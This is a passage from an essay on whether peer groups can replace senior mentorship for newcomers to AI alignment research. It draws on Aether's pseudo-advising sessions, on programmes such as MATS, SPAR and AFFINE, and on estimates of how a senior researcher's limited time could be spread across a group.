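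Employers value independence. Organisations told MATS that three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Someone who has sustained a project for a year with only peer support has given evidence of independence that a fellowship may not provide, but they still have to show that the project was worth the time.

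### What peers lack

The main argument against relying on peers is that they haven't yet developed research taste. Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because finding out whether an idea was good often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year to learn from. If a project takes four months, a peer with two years' experience has seen the results of six projects of their own, while a senior researcher who has worked for ten years and supervised three people throughout has seen the results of about 120 projects.

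A peer group can narrow this gap a little. Four members finish 12 projects a year between them, and each can learn from all 12 if the others describe honestly how theirs went. But if nobody in the group understands why an experiment failed, they may learn less from it than a senior researcher would.

Taste also covers smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next, and researchers often find out within days whether they chose well. *How I Think About My Research Process* recommends learning by trying things, making predictions and checking them, and treats a mentor as a way to speed this up. Peers can practise together by writing down what they expect each experiment to show before running it, but they can't shorten the wait to find out whether the whole project was a good idea.

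The independent researcher in London who asked on a forum for people to co-work with felt this delay. After nine months of building skills and a few months of independent research, the researcher had come close to getting jobs at local organisations. Without feedback from more experienced people, the researcher found it hard to develop research skills and to know whether to stick with an idea or try another. Yet the forum post asked for peers, perhaps because they were the help that seemed available.

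Peers can also share the same gaps in knowledge. Someone in the discussion about the study group replied that two learners make different mistakes, so each can correct small errors that would slow the other down. That seems right for a mathematics textbook, which also contains the correct answer. It's less convincing when neither peer knows, for example, which approaches the field tried and abandoned five years ago. People often don't publish failures, so a newcomer may only be able to learn about them from someone who was there.

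References are the hardest thing for peers to provide. The shortage of senior researchers leads newcomers to rely on peers, but it also makes a senior researcher's recommendation more important. According to interviews by MATS, organisations with little time for supervision can't risk hiring someone who turns out to need a lot of it.

However, peers gain seniority over time. Rohan Subramani founded Aether as an independent group with others at a similar stage, and he is now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, according to Foresight Institute's *Rohan Subramani*. A former peer in such a job knows how their old collaborators work, and employers have more reason to trust the former peer's judgement. Grantmakers may have to stay out of decisions about their friends, and nobody can count on a peer becoming a grantmaker. But a peer group may well provide better references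 after five years than in its first year.

### Aether's experiment with pseudo-advising

Aether has come closest to testing peers as advisers in alignment research. In 2025 its members planned weekly pseudo-advising sessions. They invited MATS scholars staying in London for the programme's extension, and some came.

The group recommended ambitious questions that were fun to discuss, such as how people choose a research direction, and questions about methods, such as which benchmarks researchers use to measure what AI agents can do. Anybody in the room might know the answer to a methods question. Members also thought that just working out what to ask could help them find good smaller problems.

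The sessions felt fairly similar to brainstorming about projects, though they were probably better for generating fresh ideas. Members didn't find the sessions reliably valuable, so they held them less often. Sometimes the group knew what to do but struggled to do it. At other times, it couldn't reach anyone who could answer its most pressing questions.

If peers can't help with execution problems, that is only weak evidence that senior feedback would be better. When a training run keeps crashing, an hour on research strategy with an eminent scientist won't fix it either. Such problems are a reason to avoid a fixed weekly meeting. When nobody in the group can answer a question, that does suggest a limit to peer feedback, although a single senior researcher would also be unable to answer some questions. A group could circulate its question first, invite anyone who might know the answer, and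 cancel the meeting if nobody has a question that week.

Aether's members relied on more than their peers. In a July update, Aether (2025) named four advisers, from the Astera Institute, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and LawZero. All three members had been through MATS, one of them with Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, who now advised the group. They also had about $200,000 in funding. Most independent researchers have much less than this.

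Because Aether had advisers, its experience is hard to apply to a group without any. Members could take their hardest questions to the advisers, which may have left fewer for the peer sessions. A group with nobody else to ask might value the sessions more, or might bring more questions that no one present could answer. By January 2026, Aether listed five advisers for the same three researchers, one more than before, so it was evidently not replacing its advisers with peers. The addition doesn't show how much their advice was worth, since an adviser may require very little from a group.

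### Which of a supervisor's jobs peers can do

"Senior feedback" covers several kinds of help, and peers are much better at some than others. The table gives a judgement of how well peers can do each of a supervisor's jobs and provide the company that colleagues would.

| Job | Can peers do it? | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | First-hand reports from researchers |
| Deadlines | Mostly, if the partner is reliable | Experiments on reporting progress, largely on health goals |
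| Criticism of plans and drafts | Well for clarity and logic, poorly for missing knowledge | Small classroom studies of writing; argument for research plans |
| Technical help | Sometimes | Mostly argument, plus Aether's experience |
| Choosing a direction | Only partly | Mostly argument; studies of doctoral students who lost eminent professors |
| References | Barely, at first | Interviews with employers and funders |

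Peers may be better than senior researchers at providing company and deadlines. Someone who has wasted two weeks will probably admit it more readily to a peer than to a person whose recommendation they need. A peer is also more likely to be free to meet every week.

When peers criticize each other's work, having more readers can make up for inexperience, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knows, such as the existence of an earlier paper.

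Someone's ability to help with a technical problem depends more on whether they have met the same problem than on their seniority. Seniority matters more when the code runs but the method is wrong, because then there is no error message to prompt the researcher to ask for help.

Direction includes stopping projects as well as choosing them. Peers can help a researcher stop a project by holding them to a stopping rule set in advance. Olah also suggests that every year or two, researchers set aside a week or two to list the most promising directions and ask what they would choose if starting from scratch. A group can schedule this review and make sure it happens.

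Helping someone choose a project is harder for peers. The evidence that senior researchers do it better is indirect, because the German doctoral students lost more than advice, and the Australian and New Zealand survey recorded only what people felt they lacked. The argument for senior advice on direction is still strong, since peers have seen few projects succeed or fail.

### What a little senior time could do

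If peers can do most of the frequent jobs, a senior researcher can save their time for the rest. Fellows at Pivotal Research have weekly one-to-one meetings with a mentor. If each meeting lasts an hour, a senior researcher with four mentees spends about 17 hours a month in meetings (4 × 52/12). If the four mentees form a peer group and meet the senior researcher together once a month, that falls to one hour.

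The next table compares these arrangements with two others for the same four people. The last column shows how many people the researcher could see by spending all 17 hours on that arrangement.

| Arrangement | Senior's hours a month | Share per person | People reached in 17 hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour a week with each person | 17.3 | 4.3 hours | 4 |
| An hour a week with the whole group | 4.3 | 65 minutes | 16 |
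| An hour a month with the whole group | 1 | 15 minutes | 69 |
| Half an hour on each person's choice of project, every six months | 0.3 | 5 minutes | 208 |

These figures leave out preparation. If the senior researcher spends 20 minutes reading about each member's work before the monthly meeting, the total rises to two hours and 20 minutes. That is still much less than 17 hours, and the weekly meetings would need some preparation too. Nobody could follow 69 projects properly, so the practical saving is that the researcher gives up two or three hours a month instead of 17. A busy researcher may agree to that even if they would refuse to take on four mentees.

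The group also gets much less of the senior researcher's time. Fifteen minutes a month is enough to decide between two plans, but probably too little for the senior researcher to learn how somebody works. These conversations might therefore improve a project without leading to a strong reference. A researcher who needs both could ask to work with the senior researcher on something small, such as one experiment for a paper.

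#### Reviewing only the choice of project

If a senior researcher can spare only an hour or two, the best time to ask for it is probably before a project starts. A bad choice of project can waste six months, and it is the mistake peers are least equipped to notice. Olah suggests listing research ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the ones where the researcher and mentor still disagree after thinking about it. He presents this as a quick substitute for spending months on each idea.

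A peer group could adapt the exercise. Each of four members writes down five ideas, and everyone rates all 20 without seeing the others' scores. A senior researcher then rates them, and they discuss the few ideas where the scores differ most. If the peers gave an idea eight and the senior researcher gave it two, the explanation might be a paper from 2022 or an obstacle that the group didn't know about. Each member gets 20 comparisons in an afternoon, whereas finished projects would provide perhaps three in a year.

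Members risk learning to predict one person's taste, including its mistakes. Jha and colleagues describe a divided field, so it would help to repeat the exercise with someone who has different priorities. An idea that both people rate highly is a safer choice. If they disagree, the idea may still be good, but its author should know which assumption it depends on.

#### Letting peers answer what they can

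In another arrangement, members collect questions during the month and try to answer them before the senior researcher sees any. For the sycophancy experiment, the group can work out how many questions the test needs and why the code is slow. It can also find the two earlier papers once somebody knows the right search term. The group then asks the senior researcher only whether those papers leave anything worth testing, and includes a short summary of both.

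This saves the senior researcher from explaining things that are easy to look up. But it works only for questions that someone in the group thought to ask, and newcomers often don't know what to worry about, so they should also send the plan itself and ask what they have missed. Peers could also confidently give a wrong answer, so it makes sense to include a list of their answers. A senior researcher can read ten answers in a couple of minutes and object to one.

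*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program* describes how hard it can be to delegate senior work. The organiser had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and expected teammates with more technical skill to write it. But the work also required clear communication, an understanding of what alignment research needs, several free hours a day and an interest in doing it, and only the organiser had all of these. Guides to the programme's research tracks took far longer than expected too, because the technical teammates also had a lot of reading and mathematics to do first.

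The programme started two weeks late, and about 15 of the 298 people who signed up took part. The delay and disorganisation may explain most of that drop, so the turnout is weak evidence about whether people can do research without mentors. It does suggest that technical skill alone doesn't qualify someone to give senior feedback. The organiser plans to ask experienced alignment researchers for help earlier next time.

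#### Near-peers and shared supervisors

Many training programmes already divide the supervisor's jobs. At LASR Labs, teams of three or four share one experienced supervisor for 13 weeks while they write a paper, and the programme looks for people who like group accountability. AIAF planned an eight-week fellowship in which its alignment team would give research direction and a research manager would work with the teams every day.

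MATS also employs research managers, who guide and support its scholars while outside mentors advise on the research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that someone can be a great research manager without being a great researcher. If so, the field may find it easier to supply good help with planning and deadlines than good judgement about research direction. But research managers are also scarce, and an independent group will rarely be able to afford one, so its members could take turns doing part of the job.

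Feedback from near-peers can partly replace senior feedback. SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with mentees, generally accepts mentors who are at least as experienced as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar. Someone at that level may have finished only a few projects, but will remember which mistakes wasted the most time, and may know a senior researcher who would answer an occasional question.

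AI Safety Camp comes close to running without senior mentors. For its online programme from January to April 2026, it invited people with an idea and "some research experience" to lead projects. The organisers offered to help turn each idea into a plan. Project leads then chose their teams from the applicants and were responsible for guiding the work. So outside help comes mainly at the beginning, and people at a similar level can do the rest together. But some leads may have far more experience than the minimum, and a team whose plan fails in the second month may want outside advice.

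### Peer teaching with mentors in the building

AFFINE's organisers relied on peers more than most, with senior researchers close by. They brought 30 people together for a month. Most had a technical background, and their knowledge of alignment varied. An app collected reading material and let participants mark the topics they were willing to explain, so that others could find a volunteer and book a session for the next day. The organisers thought teaching a subject forces people to reorganise their own understanding of it.

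The seminar's organizers report that participants acquired most of their expertise from each other, and they want to leave more unscheduled time for this at the next seminar. They don't explain how they measured where the expertise came from. Their retrospective also thanks 19 mentors who gave talks, ran workshops and advised people individually, though some stayed only part of the month. There were nearly two mentors for every three participants, so somebody nearby would probably notice if a peer explained something badly, whereas a group of four beginners on a video call has no mentor to catch such mistakes.

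On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. One month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from it. The organisers wrote that the numbers don't matter. A month is too soon to judge a long-term effect, and people who have just enjoyed an intense experience together tend to rate it highly.

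Unusually, the seminar's organisers also wanted participants to think about the whole alignment problem without producing anything, and found that participants didn't believe this until told plainly. Peer teaching may suit such exploration better than it suits finishing an experiment, where a wrong decision about method can ruin the result. AFFINE therefore doesn't show whether peers who teach each other go on to do better research.

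For the next seminar, the organisers want to assign each participant a mentor for open-ended guidance, while keeping the peer teaching and expanding the app. An independent group could copy this by asking one senior researcher to advise members who are choosing a project or thinking of abandoning one.
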